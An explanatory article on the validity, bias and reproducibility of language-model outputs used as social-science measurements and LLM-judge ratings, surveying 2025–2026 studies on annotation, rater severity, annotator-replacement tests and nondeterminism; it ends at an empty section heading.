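# Language model outputs as measurements: validity and bias inherited from training data

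## What does it mean to measure something with a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The continuation can be the answer to a question, so people can use the model to sort, score or judge other texts. Social scientists, economists and developers of AI systems have done this widely since about 2023. They ask a model whether a post is offensive, or which of two chatbot replies is better, and record its answers as data. They are using the model to turn something nobody can observe directly, such as how offensive a post is, into a number, which people used to do with word counts or paid readers.

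Methodologists use the word "construct" for the concept that a study sets out to measure, such as policy uncertainty, trust, offensiveness or the helpfulness of a chatbot. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, treat measuring a construct as deliberate simplification. In their notation, a function m maps a complicated reality U to something much smaller, m(U), as when a thousand-word newspaper article is reduced to a single digit, 0 or 1. Many different functions could produce that digit, and they may lead a study to different conclusions. AI has made it easy to build dozens of them, so the hard part is now choosing one and defending the choice.

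### From an article to a number

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 news articles and wants to know what share of them express uncertainty about economic policy. To answer this question, Baker, Bloom and Davis published an index in 2016 that counts an article if it contains at least one word from each of three lists: "economic" or "economy", a policy word such as "Congress" or "deficit", and "uncertain" or "uncertainty". They also had teams of human readers label about 12,000 articles. Hartley (2025) reused those labels in *Narratives to Numbers*, keeping 10,393 articles after dropping duplicates and articles whose text had been lost.

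The researcher first needs a codebook, the written rules for what counts as an instance of the construct. The researcher then needs a prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each article. In *Beyond Keywords*, Trust (2026) based the prompt on the guidelines that Baker and colleagues had given their human readers. The model must check whether the article mentions economic uncertainty, and then whether it explicitly ties that uncertainty to something a government does or fails to do. An article about recession fears alone gets "EPU=0", but one that links those fears to a pending tax reform gets "EPU=1". The prompt also lists eight policy areas that qualify, from interest rates to welfare programmes.

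Annotation means assigning such a label according to a codebook. The instrument is the whole procedure that produces the label: the model, its version, the prompt, the settings and the rule for extracting the answer from the output. Strictly speaking, changing any of these parts creates a different instrument.

If the model labels 1,800 of 10,000 articles with a 1, the estimated share is 18%. This share is a downstream estimate, a term for any quantity that a researcher computes from the labels. Most studies go further, combining monthly shares into an index and then using the index in a regression.

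Hartley also tested how the choice of labels affects later results, using models that had been trained further on the human labels instead of prompted. The best of them recovered 82% of the articles that the human readers had flagged, against 45% for the keyword rule. When Hartley related monthly stock returns from 1900 to 1950 to changes in the index, the published keyword index gave the negative coefficient known from earlier work (−0.033), but the model-based indices, despite their better labels, gave −0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hartley's explanation is that the keyword rule had picked up mainly alarmed coverage, while the model also included routine policy news that human readers do count as policy uncertainty. The model-based indices also draw on a different newspaper archive from the published index, which makes the two harder to compare. Still, when Hartley kept only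 the negative-sounding articles within the new archive, the coefficient returned to −0.029 at the most lenient cut-off, which a difference in archives alone would not easily produce.

Annotation of this sort is one of three uses of a model as a measuring device. Another is grading, in which a developer asks one model, often called an "LLM judge", to score the outputs of an AI system. For example, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how well their own model followed instructions, and the average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during training. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that this kind of rating belongs with the measurement of ideology or democracy, because concepts such as "demeaning text" or "mathematical reasoning" are just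 as abstract and contested.

The remaining use is simulating survey respondents. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it a survey question, and records the reply as if that person had given it. The answer comes entirely from the model and the description, so there is no article to check it against.

### Reliability, validity and systematic error

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result. If the researcher has the model label the 10,000 articles twice and 9,700 labels match, the instrument is fairly reliable, but it may still not measure economic policy uncertainty (EPU). A model that answered "EPU=1" whenever the word "crisis" appeared would give identical labels on every run, but it would mislabel an article that called an earthquake a crisis.

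The crisis-counter lacks construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading the scores as measures of the intended construct. Construct validity can fail because the codebook defines the concept badly. For example, it might count every election story as policy uncertainty when the research question concerns taxes and tariffs. It can also fail because the model does not apply a sound codebook. Dell and Rambachan use "construct validity" only for the match between concept and definition, and call the match between definition and procedure "observational validity". Wallach and colleagues separate conceptual from operational debates in much the same way. The distinction is useful in practice because more computing power or a better model can help only with applying the definition.

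Disagreement with human readers doesn't always mean the model is wrong, because borderline cases of a vague concept may have no right answer. The human readers in the policy-uncertainty audit recorded how sure they were of each label. Hartley's preferred model disagreed with them on 37% of the articles whose labels they were unsure of and on 18% of those whose labels they were sure of.

Systematic error tends to go in one direction, or varies with some feature of the item, so averaging does not remove it. If 2,000 of the 10,000 articles truly express policy uncertainty, a model that classifies 90% of each kind of article correctly will miss 200 real cases and raise 800 false alarms. It will therefore count 2,600 articles, or 26% when the true share is 20%. Increasing the sample to ten million articles with the same true share would still give 26%.

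Errors that vary with the item are harder to notice. Suppose half the articles come from a financial daily and half from a tabloid, and 20% of the articles in each are relevant. The model wrongly flags 5% of the irrelevant articles in both papers, but it misses 10% of the relevant ones in the daily and 50% in the tabloid, where the wording is looser. The estimated share is then 22% for the daily and 14% for the tabloid. The overall estimate of 18% is close to the true 20%, but the eight-point gap between the papers comes entirely from the model's errors.

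Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, had models read what baseball fans wrote after a game and predict the 0-to-10 rating that the same fans had given, across roughly 10,000 surveys. The baseline setup came within one point 67% of the time. Of its large errors, 86% were too low, and they clustered where fans complained about queues, parking or exits but still rated the day highly. Hong and colleagues attribute part of this to a bias in the model, which better instructions can reduce, and part to the fans, who write about annoyances but rate the whole experience. They say their data cannot fully separate the two. Either cause would make a stadium with bad parking come out too low when predicted ratings are used to compare stadiums. A researcher can estimate and correct for such errors with a validation sample, a set of items drawn at random from the material and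 carefully labelled.

No single test establishes construct validity. Researchers collect several kinds of evidence, and for the news articles the main ones would look like this:

- Face validity: a reader who skims a hundred labels and the monthly totals finds them plausible.
- Convergent validity: the labels agree with accepted measurements of the same construct, usually those of trained human coders.
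- Discriminant validity: the labels do not merely follow a neighbouring concept, such as gloomy tone or news about war.
- Predictive validity: the monthly share moves with outside facts that ought to accompany policy uncertainty, such as firms postponing investment.
- Hypothesis validity: the labels bear out what theory already leads one to expect, for instance a rise before close elections.
- Content validity: the labels cover every part of the construct, trade and regulation as well as interest rates.

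Wallach and colleagues add a seventh, consequential validity, which concerns what happens to people when somebody acts on the measurements.

### Why the answers depend on the training corpus

A dictionary rule is open to inspection; a language model's rule is not, and its origin is unusual for a measuring device. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain the mechanism to social scientists as an enormous logistic regression. The model converts the prompt and the article into a long list of numbers h, its internal summary of the text. Each possible next token $t_i$ (a word or piece of a word) has its own list of weights $w_i$, and its probability is

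$$P(t_i \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h)}.$$

If the model assigns "1" a higher probability than "0" after "EPU=", the article will usually get the label 1. Fang and colleagues stress that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label.

The weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a large collection of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. The model learns to use a phrase like "policy uncertainty" from how people used those words, and similar ones, in the collection, so nobody has to enter a definition. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. The developer first trains it on examples of instructions with good responses. People or other models then rate the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated replies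 more likely. The training corpus is the text from both rounds.

Levine and colleagues made the dependence easy to see. They trained their model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. For comparison, they trained a model with the same architecture, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, on 260 billion tokens from the modern web. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on factual knowledge, but about half the gap disappeared when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They suspect that bad scans of old print explain some of the remaining gap. Talkie's account of 2026 featured steamships, railroads and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

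Post-training also affects how a model writes. Levine and colleagues drew their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar old books to avoid modern influence, but they used a modern model to rate the replies, and a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles after that stage. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. Every response in their post-training examples uses only words from a passage printed before 1913, plus a short list of function words, because they hold that modern habits remain in the wording even after filtering removes modern facts.

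Even facts are hard to filter out of training data. An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt's legislation of 1933, although its corpus was supposed to end in 1930. Its developers had assembled that corpus themselves, and a researcher who uses a commercial model to label news articles knows far less about its training data.

A model's dependence on its training data is not in itself a defect. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for them, partly because Anthropic thinks a model that learned from human writing will tend to reason with human ideas. Learning from human writing is also why a model can give a sensible answer when a researcher asks about "policy uncertainty" in plain English. But if the researcher doesn't define the term, its meaning in the model's answer will depend on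 how the training data used it.

### How researchers check their measurements

Researchers who measure things with language models often leave the term "measurement" undefined. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, screened 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight leading journals in political science, psychology, sociology and general social science. They found 27 papers, about one in eighty, that prompted a language model for a number or category describing a social concept. These papers contained 50 separate measurement tasks. The model annotated data in 47 of them and simulated survey participants in the other 3. Desai and colleagues judged 38 of the tasks highly central to the paper's claims. Their survey excluded studies of the models themselves, so it mostly doesn't cover the grading of AI systems.

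For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers referred to the concept by a word or short phrase and did not try to define it. One prompt just asked whether a post was "offensive". Only 4 tasks had a prompt with detailed rules for what to include and exclude. Other researchers have found that detailed definitions sometimes make a model's labels worse, but Desai and colleagues want a definition mainly because, without one, nobody can check whether the labels match what the researcher meant.

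The papers reported no validation for 8 tasks, 5 of which were used in a main analysis. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one type of evidence, nearly always convergent. Desai and colleagues count 39 tasks with a convergent check in their text and 38 in their chart, far more than for any other type. Some papers compared the model with several trained coders, while others compared it with an off-the-shelf word-counting tool that nobody had validated for the task. In one case, the human labels covered only 50 of 68,000 posts. If one post in twenty belongs to the category of interest, a sample of 50 contains about two or three such posts, too few to assess how the model handles that category.

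The survey is small, and some papers may have run checks they did not report, but other reviews reach similar conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) includes a review of 93 papers on annotation with language models. A large fraction of them recommend the practice without rigorous validation, and only 8 advise against it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) finds that the early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on correlation with human scores, which is again evidence of convergent validity, and that the human scores were often of doubtful quality.

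Vague concepts are an old problem in social science. Human coders get vague instructions too, but they can ask what the researcher means, and they often share training that leads them to fill the gaps in similar ways. Desai and colleagues point out that a model's interpretation of "offensive" belongs to no scholarly tradition and represents no identifiable group. So it is unclear what kind of evidence the resulting label is, and methodologists disagree over whether to treat it as an instrument reading or one rater's opinion. Researchers also can't be sure what the label has inherited from a training corpus that they did not choose and usually cannot inspect.

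## Is the output a measurement or one rater's judgement?

Suppose the model has labelled all 10,000 articles, giving the researcher a column of zeros and ones. Methodologists would describe that column in four ways. Some would treat it as instrument readings, and others as the work of one coder, who may be strict or lenient. Some economists treat each label as a guess at what careful human readers would have said. Sceptics doubt that the labels express anybody's judgement. Each description calls for a different kind of check.

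### The model as an instrument

The argument for calling the model an instrument is that it applies the same procedure to every article. People who read thousands of articles get tired, forget parts of the codebook and change their minds about borderline cases. A fixed model with a fixed prompt runs the same calculation on article 9,000 as on article 40, and anyone with access to that model can run it again. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, but a researcher can remove most of it by lowering a setting called temperature. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had six cheaper models score essays with the temperature at zero, and their scores barely changed from run to run.

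The comparison with a thermometer is weaker than it looks, though. People know why mercury expands, and they can check a thermometer against freezing and boiling water. Nobody can work out a language model's rule from its billions of parameters, and Dell and Rambachan point out that its biases can vary between kinds of input in ways that people predict badly. The same calculation can therefore amount to a stricter standard for a financial daily than for a tabloid.

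A researcher could define the construct by the output. "Economic policy uncertainty" would then mean whatever a particular model answers to a particular prompt, and the model could never be wrong. (Philosophers call the general idea operationalism, the view that a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it.) Dell and Rambachan grant that this position is consistent but find its consequences hard to accept. An economist who used ChatGPT and one who used Claude would be studying different constructs, as would two who gave the same model different prompts. Their results could not confirm or contradict each other, even if they had set out to answer the same question. With each new model, researchers would also have to decide whether to redo every finding that rested on the old one.

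Their deeper objection is that the definition reverses the order of research, in which the researcher starts with a question about policy uncertainty and then chooses a measurement that helps answer it. If the output defines the concept, the researcher has no grounds for preferring one model to another, because every model, even the crisis-counter, would measure its own construct perfectly. Defining a concept by the output makes sense only when the output itself is the object of study, for instance when somebody wants to know how a given chatbot rates job applicants.

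### The model as a way to scale up human reading

If something outside the model has to fix what the labels mean, the obvious candidate is the procedure that the researcher would have used with unlimited time and money. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, write this procedure as a function f*. Applied to a text r, it gives the value the researcher actually wants:

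$$V_r = f^*(r).$$

Usually f* means careful reading by the researcher or an expert. The model supplies an inexpensive guess, $\hat V_r$, and the error is $V_r - \hat V_r$. Dell and Rambachan describe this as a missing-data problem. If trained readers have labelled a random 500 of the 10,000 articles, the other 9,500 labels are missing, and the model fills them in. The researcher can compare the model's labels with the readers' labels on the 500 articles and use the errors to correct the estimated share.

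This approach requires no theory of how the model works. The model doesn't have to be accurate either, since a poor one only makes the corrected estimate less precise. Ludwig and colleagues argue that, with this approach, simulated survey respondents can amplify a small sample of real answers but cannot fully replace it.

Dell and Rambachan say their approach privileges an explicit criterion, though it may seem to assume that people are right whenever they disagree with a model. Human labels are useful because somebody can check them against the codebook. Administrative records or scientific instruments will do as well where they can supply the criterion.

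A more serious difficulty is that f*, a procedure the researcher would be satisfied with, may not exist. Ludwig and colleagues assume it does. That is reasonable when the question is whether an article attributes uncertainty to a pending tariff, but less so for offensiveness, because two trained readers can both follow the codebook and still disagree. Dell and Rambachan take remaining disagreement as a sign that the definition may need work. That is often right, but some concepts will stay contested however long the codebook gets. Dell and Rambachan also allow for researchers who would rather treat every label, human or not, as a noisy measurement of the same hidden quantity, but those researchers need to know what kinds of errors raters make.

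### The model as a rater

Examiners have studied that question for about a century, mostly with essays. They look for severity, a rater's tendency to score lower than others do. If one rater gives every essay 100 points less than another does, their scores correlate perfectly, but a student near the pass mark can pass with one and fail with the other. They also look for halo, where a general impression influences separate marks, so that an essay with a good argument also gets a generous mark for grammar.

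The standard tool for separating these effects is the many-facet Rasch model. For essay n, rater j, criterion d and repetition r, it compares the probability of score category k with that of the category just below:

$$\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k.$$

Here θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of the criterion, ρ a small effect of the repetition and τ the difficulty of the step up to category k. If one rater's α is larger than another's by 1, that rater's odds of giving the higher category are about 37% of the other's. If the errors that the equation doesn't explain in a rater's scores for argument and grammar rise and fall together, a shared impression is probably affecting both scores, which is known as halo.

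Sunkavalli applied these methods to language models in August 2026. Twelve models from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from a 2012 competition, all of which two trained raters had marked. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses in advance and reported those that failed, but the evidence for the registration date is Sunkavalli's own records.

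On the Brazilian essays, which are scored out of 1,000, the most lenient model (Llama 3.3) gave an average score 219 points higher than the most severe (Claude Sonnet 4.6). All twelve models' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a grader by correlation would have seen almost no difference between them. The human scores came from practice websites that don't document their raters, so it is uncertain how far any model is from a proper human standard, but this doesn't affect the gaps between the models.

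The English essays allow a fairer comparison with people. The two trained raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, while the models were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Because eleven raters will naturally spread more widely than two, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' was still 8 to 15 times as large. Every model was stricter than the trained raters on all four essay sets. The best model came closer to the human scores than the two raters came to each other, but only on one of the four sets. Asking a model again made its score steadier but no closer to the human one.

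The halo results suggest that such comparisons can mislead. The preregistered analysis compared the models' halo on the Brazilian essays with the trained raters' halo on the English ones, and the models seemed slightly worse. But when Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the two raters, no model showed more halo than the rater who showed the most. Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether the models show more halo than the raters. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the models' halo.

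A model's scoring can change overnight, whereas human raters drift over years. Sonnet 4.5 scored the Brazilian essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 then scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. Llama 4 was 71 points stricter than Llama 3.3, and Opus 4.6 was 19 points stricter than Opus 4.5. All twelve models ran on one commercial platform, so changes in the platform's software may account for part of these shifts. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' scores fall sharply even if their writing had not changed. If essay quality were defined as whatever the current Sonnet outputs, that fall would have been a real decline in quality. Under such a definition, the construct would also have disappeared when Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli in the middle of the study.

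Known severity is easy to adjust for, but the adjustment removes only part of the error. With 100 human-scored essays as anchors, subtracting each model's average offset reduced the typical error on the Brazilian essays from 191 points to 160. The rest remained because each model's severity changed with the language and the rubric. On two of the four English sets, the models were also relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. Nova Lite's pass/fail decisions were still poor after the adjustment. At a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the adjustment, and afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

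### The alternative annotator test

If the model is a rater, the researcher can ask whether it is good enough to replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for this. For the news articles, the test would work as follows.

1. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 articles, and so does the model.
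2. The researcher sets one reader aside, say Anna. For each article, the researcher computes what share of the remaining readers agree with Anna and what share agree with the model.
3. The researcher then counts how often the model's share is at least as high as Anna's. This proportion is $\rho^f$. The proportion of articles on which Anna's share is at least as high as the model's is $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
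4. A paired t-test compares the two proportions, with a tolerance ε in the model's favour.
5. The researcher repeats this for every reader and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it "wins" against at least half the readers.

The hypotheses in the fourth step are

$$H_0: \rho^f \le \rho^h - \varepsilon \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon.$$

The tolerance represents the cost of human labour. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

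Suppose the model does better than Anna on 8 of 100 articles, Anna does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho^h$ is 0.92. Anna is slightly better, but with a tolerance of 0.15 the test rejects $H_0$ (p ≈ 0.008) and the model wins. With a tolerance of 0.1, the model doesn't win (p ≈ 0.09), so the choice of tolerance can decide the result. A "win" means only that the model is unlikely to be worse than Anna by more than the tolerance.

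Calderon and colleagues tested six models of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets. With plain instructions and no worked examples, the models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations they could attempt. Five of the six passed on yes-or-no questions about how climate articles frame their subject, the task most like labelling policy uncertainty. None passed at comparing chatbot conversations or rating summaries, though two passed on the summaries when the prompt included four examples. Results could also differ within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape.

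Newer models still often fail the test. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to datasets in which different people label different items. It replaces one of three human labels per item with the model's and checks that disagreement among the three labels does not rise by more than about 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed with the default prompt. With the best of up to five prompting methods, 95 passed, but choosing the best of several attempts also makes a pass by chance more likely. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. On a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly (0.90 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), replacing a human label with any model's lowered agreement to 0.61 or less.

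If a model and prompt pass the test, the researcher may use them instead of recruiting one more annotator from the same pool, but only for this task and this kind of text. Calderon and colleagues write that researchers can then rely on the model's labels with confidence. That seems too strong, for several reasons.

The comparison is with one annotator, whereas careful studies use several. If three readers each label 80% of articles correctly and err independently, their majority is right on about 90%. A model that only matches a single reader would therefore be less accurate than the panel.

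The test also counts mistakes without regard to their direction. On the 12 articles where the model did worse than Anna, its mistakes could be scattered, or it could have missed 12 relevant articles from the same tabloid. The test result would be the same in both cases, but the second pattern would bias a comparison between newspapers.

The result also depends on the quality of the human readers. A model gets a perfect score on Calderon and colleagues' measure by always reproducing the majority label, even when the majority is wrong, so the measure can't detect errors that the model shares with the readers. Careless readers also make the test easier to pass. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they recommend using their test only where agreement is at least 0.2. They were able to compare passing with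 accuracy on one set of images with known correct labels, and the result is reassuring for tasks with a right answer. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### Whose reading of the concept?

Sceptics think even comparing a model to a human coder is too generous. If three political scientists label articles for policy uncertainty, the labels reflect their discipline's understanding of the term. Similarly, the average label from a thousand American adults rating posts for offensiveness reflects what American adults find offensive. Desai and colleagues object that a model's labels don't represent the understanding of any such group. They cite earlier versions of this objection, including Pruss and Allen's 2025 argument against "AI jurisprudence". On this view, a researcher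 who leaves a concept undefined lets the model determine what it means.

A person who labels 100 articles well will probably label the next 100 well, and people tend to expect the same of models. Ludwig and colleagues collect cases in which this expectation failed. One model could reliably compute (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. That example dates from 2024 and current models are much better at arithmetic, but a model that labels some articles well may still label others badly. A random validation sample guards against this for the articles it was drawn from, but much less so when the researcher moves on to another decade or country.

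Refusals are a more mundane difference between a model and a human coder, who could at least explain why they balked at a post. Desai and colleagues found one study that dropped the posts that triggered a content filter, and another that repeated its request until the model returned a number. If filters catch the most offensive posts, dropping them makes a platform look milder than it is.

The sceptics are right that nobody should assume a model speaks for a group, but researchers can check how closely its labels match the group's. Omar and colleagues checked models against ratings of chatbot safety from 13 demographic groups. Four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group. The other three failed with the Latinx raters. This check works only when somebody has collected the group's own labels. The sceptical argument is therefore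 strongest against simulated respondents with no real ones to compare them with, and against prompts that leave the concept undefined. Desai and colleagues would still let researchers use models, but want them to label some of the material themselves, because working through examples sharpens the definition.

### What the disagreement changes in practice

| View | What to validate | Against what | May one model stand alone? |
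|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | That the model, prompt and settings stay fixed and give correct readings | Reference texts with settled labels | Yes, once calibrated |
| Rater | Severity, halo and agreement | Trained raters who label the same items | Only where a single human coder would be acceptable |
| Scaling device | The errors and their effect on the final estimate | A random sample labelled by the procedure the researcher would defend | Yes, even an inaccurate one, if the sample is there to correct it |
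| Sceptic | The definition, and whether the labels follow it | The written codebook and several kinds of evidence | No |

Much of the work is the same whichever view one takes of the output. A few hundred randomly drawn articles, each labelled by three trained readers, could be used for calibration, the annotator test and correcting the estimated share. Relabelling a small fixed set whenever the model changes also takes little work. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version shifts.

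The views differ on how to treat a disputed article. Suppose the model answers "EPU=1" and two of the three readers answer "EPU=0". If the model is a rater, it has one vote in four, and the article is tied. If it is a scaling device, the readers' majority label stands, and the model's answer is an error to be included in the correction. A sceptic would want to reread the codebook before deciding. For a question like the share of articles about policy uncertainty, the readers' label is the better standard, because they can give reasons for it and other researchers can dispute those reasons. Treating the model as one more vote is easier to defend for a question like offensiveness, where a fourth human reader might well have disagreed with the majority too.

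## How much do results vary between models, prompts and runs, and does averaging help?

A researcher who doubts a single label can collect more by running the model ten times on each article, trying several prompts, or asking nine models and taking the majority answer. Combining labels reduces the effect of unrelated errors, but it doesn't remove errors that all the labels share.

### Why the same prompt can give two answers

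A researcher who submits the same article with the same prompt twice may get "EPU=1" the first time and "EPU=0" the second. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) list four possible causes: deliberate sampling, numerical rounding, expert routing and silent updates. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the sampling.

Temperature divides each token's score $z_i$ (written $w_i \cdot h$ earlier) before the software turns the scores into probabilities:

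$$P(t_i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where T is the temperature. If "1" has a 60% chance against 40% for "0" at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of "1" to 69%. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

The scores themselves can still change, because computers round intermediate results and the order of additions can therefore affect the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can alter the order of additions, so the label on an article can depend on how busy the service is.

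Horace He and colleagues at the research company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect in 2025. With sampling turned off, they gave Alibaba's Qwen3 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. According to the newsletter The Signal, all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *GYROval* (2026) notes that all 1,000 answers matched once the lab used software whose results don't depend on the batch. However, settings of this kind reduce a server's capacity by about a third.

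Models with expert routing divide part of their network into "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts process a token. In a silent update, the provider changes the model or its software but keeps the name.

Researchers who want more control can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on their own machines. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments at temperature zero with fixed random seeds, in which locally run models reproduced their own output 95.6% of the time and hosted models 22.1%. The output of open-weight models can still vary when somebody else hosts them. Higton, Tucker and Barrie, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, classified sentences from British party manifestos through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosting companies,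 and found that setting the temperature to zero did not make the results reproducible. Some models also ignore the temperature setting, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) confirmed for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers.

These failures matter less for labelling than one might expect from the 22.1%, because "EPU=1" depends on one token and a long answer has hundreds of places to diverge. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how rounding affects token probabilities and concludes that it affects short answers, and probabilities close to 0 or 1, less. *M-GATE* (2026) attributes the remaining variation at temperature zero to the few items on which two options score almost equally. Most of the 10,000 articles would therefore keep their labels on a second run, and those that changed would mostly be borderline. Labels from a reasoning model are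 less stable, because its working can diverge long before the final digit.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, ran into a case where nearly every item was borderline. They wanted to know whether a model could tell, from the first steps of an arithmetic solution, that the final answer would be right. Before testing this, they required the model to rank four candidate solutions nearly the same way twice, with a typical rank correlation of at least 0.90. At temperature zero, the correlation was 0.400. They then tried a different protocol, in which the model ranked ten candidates. When they repeated the same requests the next day, agreement between the rankings was 0.78, below the required 0.99, and the project ended.

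In Zhu and Zhang's follow-up tests, repeats on the same day agreed about as well as repeats on different days (0.805 against 0.800), so silent overnight updates probably don't explain the disagreement. Four providers had similar problems. Running a model on their own server with batch-independent software helped while the server was quiet, but disagreement rose more than eightfold under heavy load. The differences between some candidates were about ten million times smaller than the noise, so their order was practically arbitrary. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks were a worst case, and the analysis rests on 31 groups of tasks and 100 replayed requests. The results are therefore weak evidence that labels in general are unstable, but they give better support to the advice to measure the noise before setting a threshold. Measuring it would have taken about 2% of the calls they made.

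Setting the temperature to zero to remove random sampling can also distort an estimate. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borderline articles a 60% chance of being labeled as policy uncertainty. Sampling at a temperature of 1 will label about 600 of them that way, while a temperature of zero will label all 1,000 that way. *GYROval* cites Miller's warning that temperature zero can bias an estimate or raise its variance.

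For these reasons, some methodologists no longer aim for identical output. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) compares a satisfactory model to a conscientious research assistant, who would label almost everything the same way a second time. The guideline in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) is that a replication succeeds if its estimates fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original mean. This standard suits the researcher with the news articles, who needs the 18% estimate to replicate but can tolerate a few changed labels.

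### Splitting the variance

Prompt wording and the choice of model are decisions and not accidents, but another competent researcher could have decided differently. Psychologists developed generalizability theory for test scores that depend on such decisions. It treats the prompt and the model as draws from a larger set of acceptable ones and estimates how much of the total variance each contributes. In a simplified version, the score of item i with prompt p, model m and repeat r is

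$$Y_{ipmr} = \mu + a_i + b_p + c_m + (ac)_{im} + e_{ipmr}.$$

Here μ is the overall average, a is how far the item lies from it, and b and c are the general leniency of the prompt and the model. The term (ac) captures a model's particular disagreement with the others about one item, and e is everything else. To separate these terms, a researcher has every model score every item with every prompt, several times over. The variance of an average over N items, P prompts, M models and R repeats is then

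$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{ac}^2}{NM} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NPMR}.$$

A study with one prompt and one model has P = M = 1, so the second and third terms stay the same size however many articles it covers. An ordinary confidence interval leaves these terms out, so as the number of articles grows, it narrows around a value that may be wrong.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines sources of variation in safety ratings. Three models each judged whether 141 chatbot replies were safe, using five prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. Disagreement between models about particular replies accounted for 44% of the variance, and prompt wording for 4%. The models largely agreed on the share of replies that were safe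 but disagreed about which ones were.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Ninety-four per cent of the ratings were "safe", so a few borderline replies drive the result, and the 44% becomes 87% under a statistical model designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Messing also treats the figure for wording as a lower bound. The practical advice depends less on these details. Using three prompts and three models without repeats cut the standard error by 49% compared with a single prompt and model, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

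The largest source of variation depends on the task. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, differences between questions accounted for 43% of the variance and prompt wording for 0.5%. On ratings of political ideology, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value only 49% of the time.

### What the variation does to conclusions

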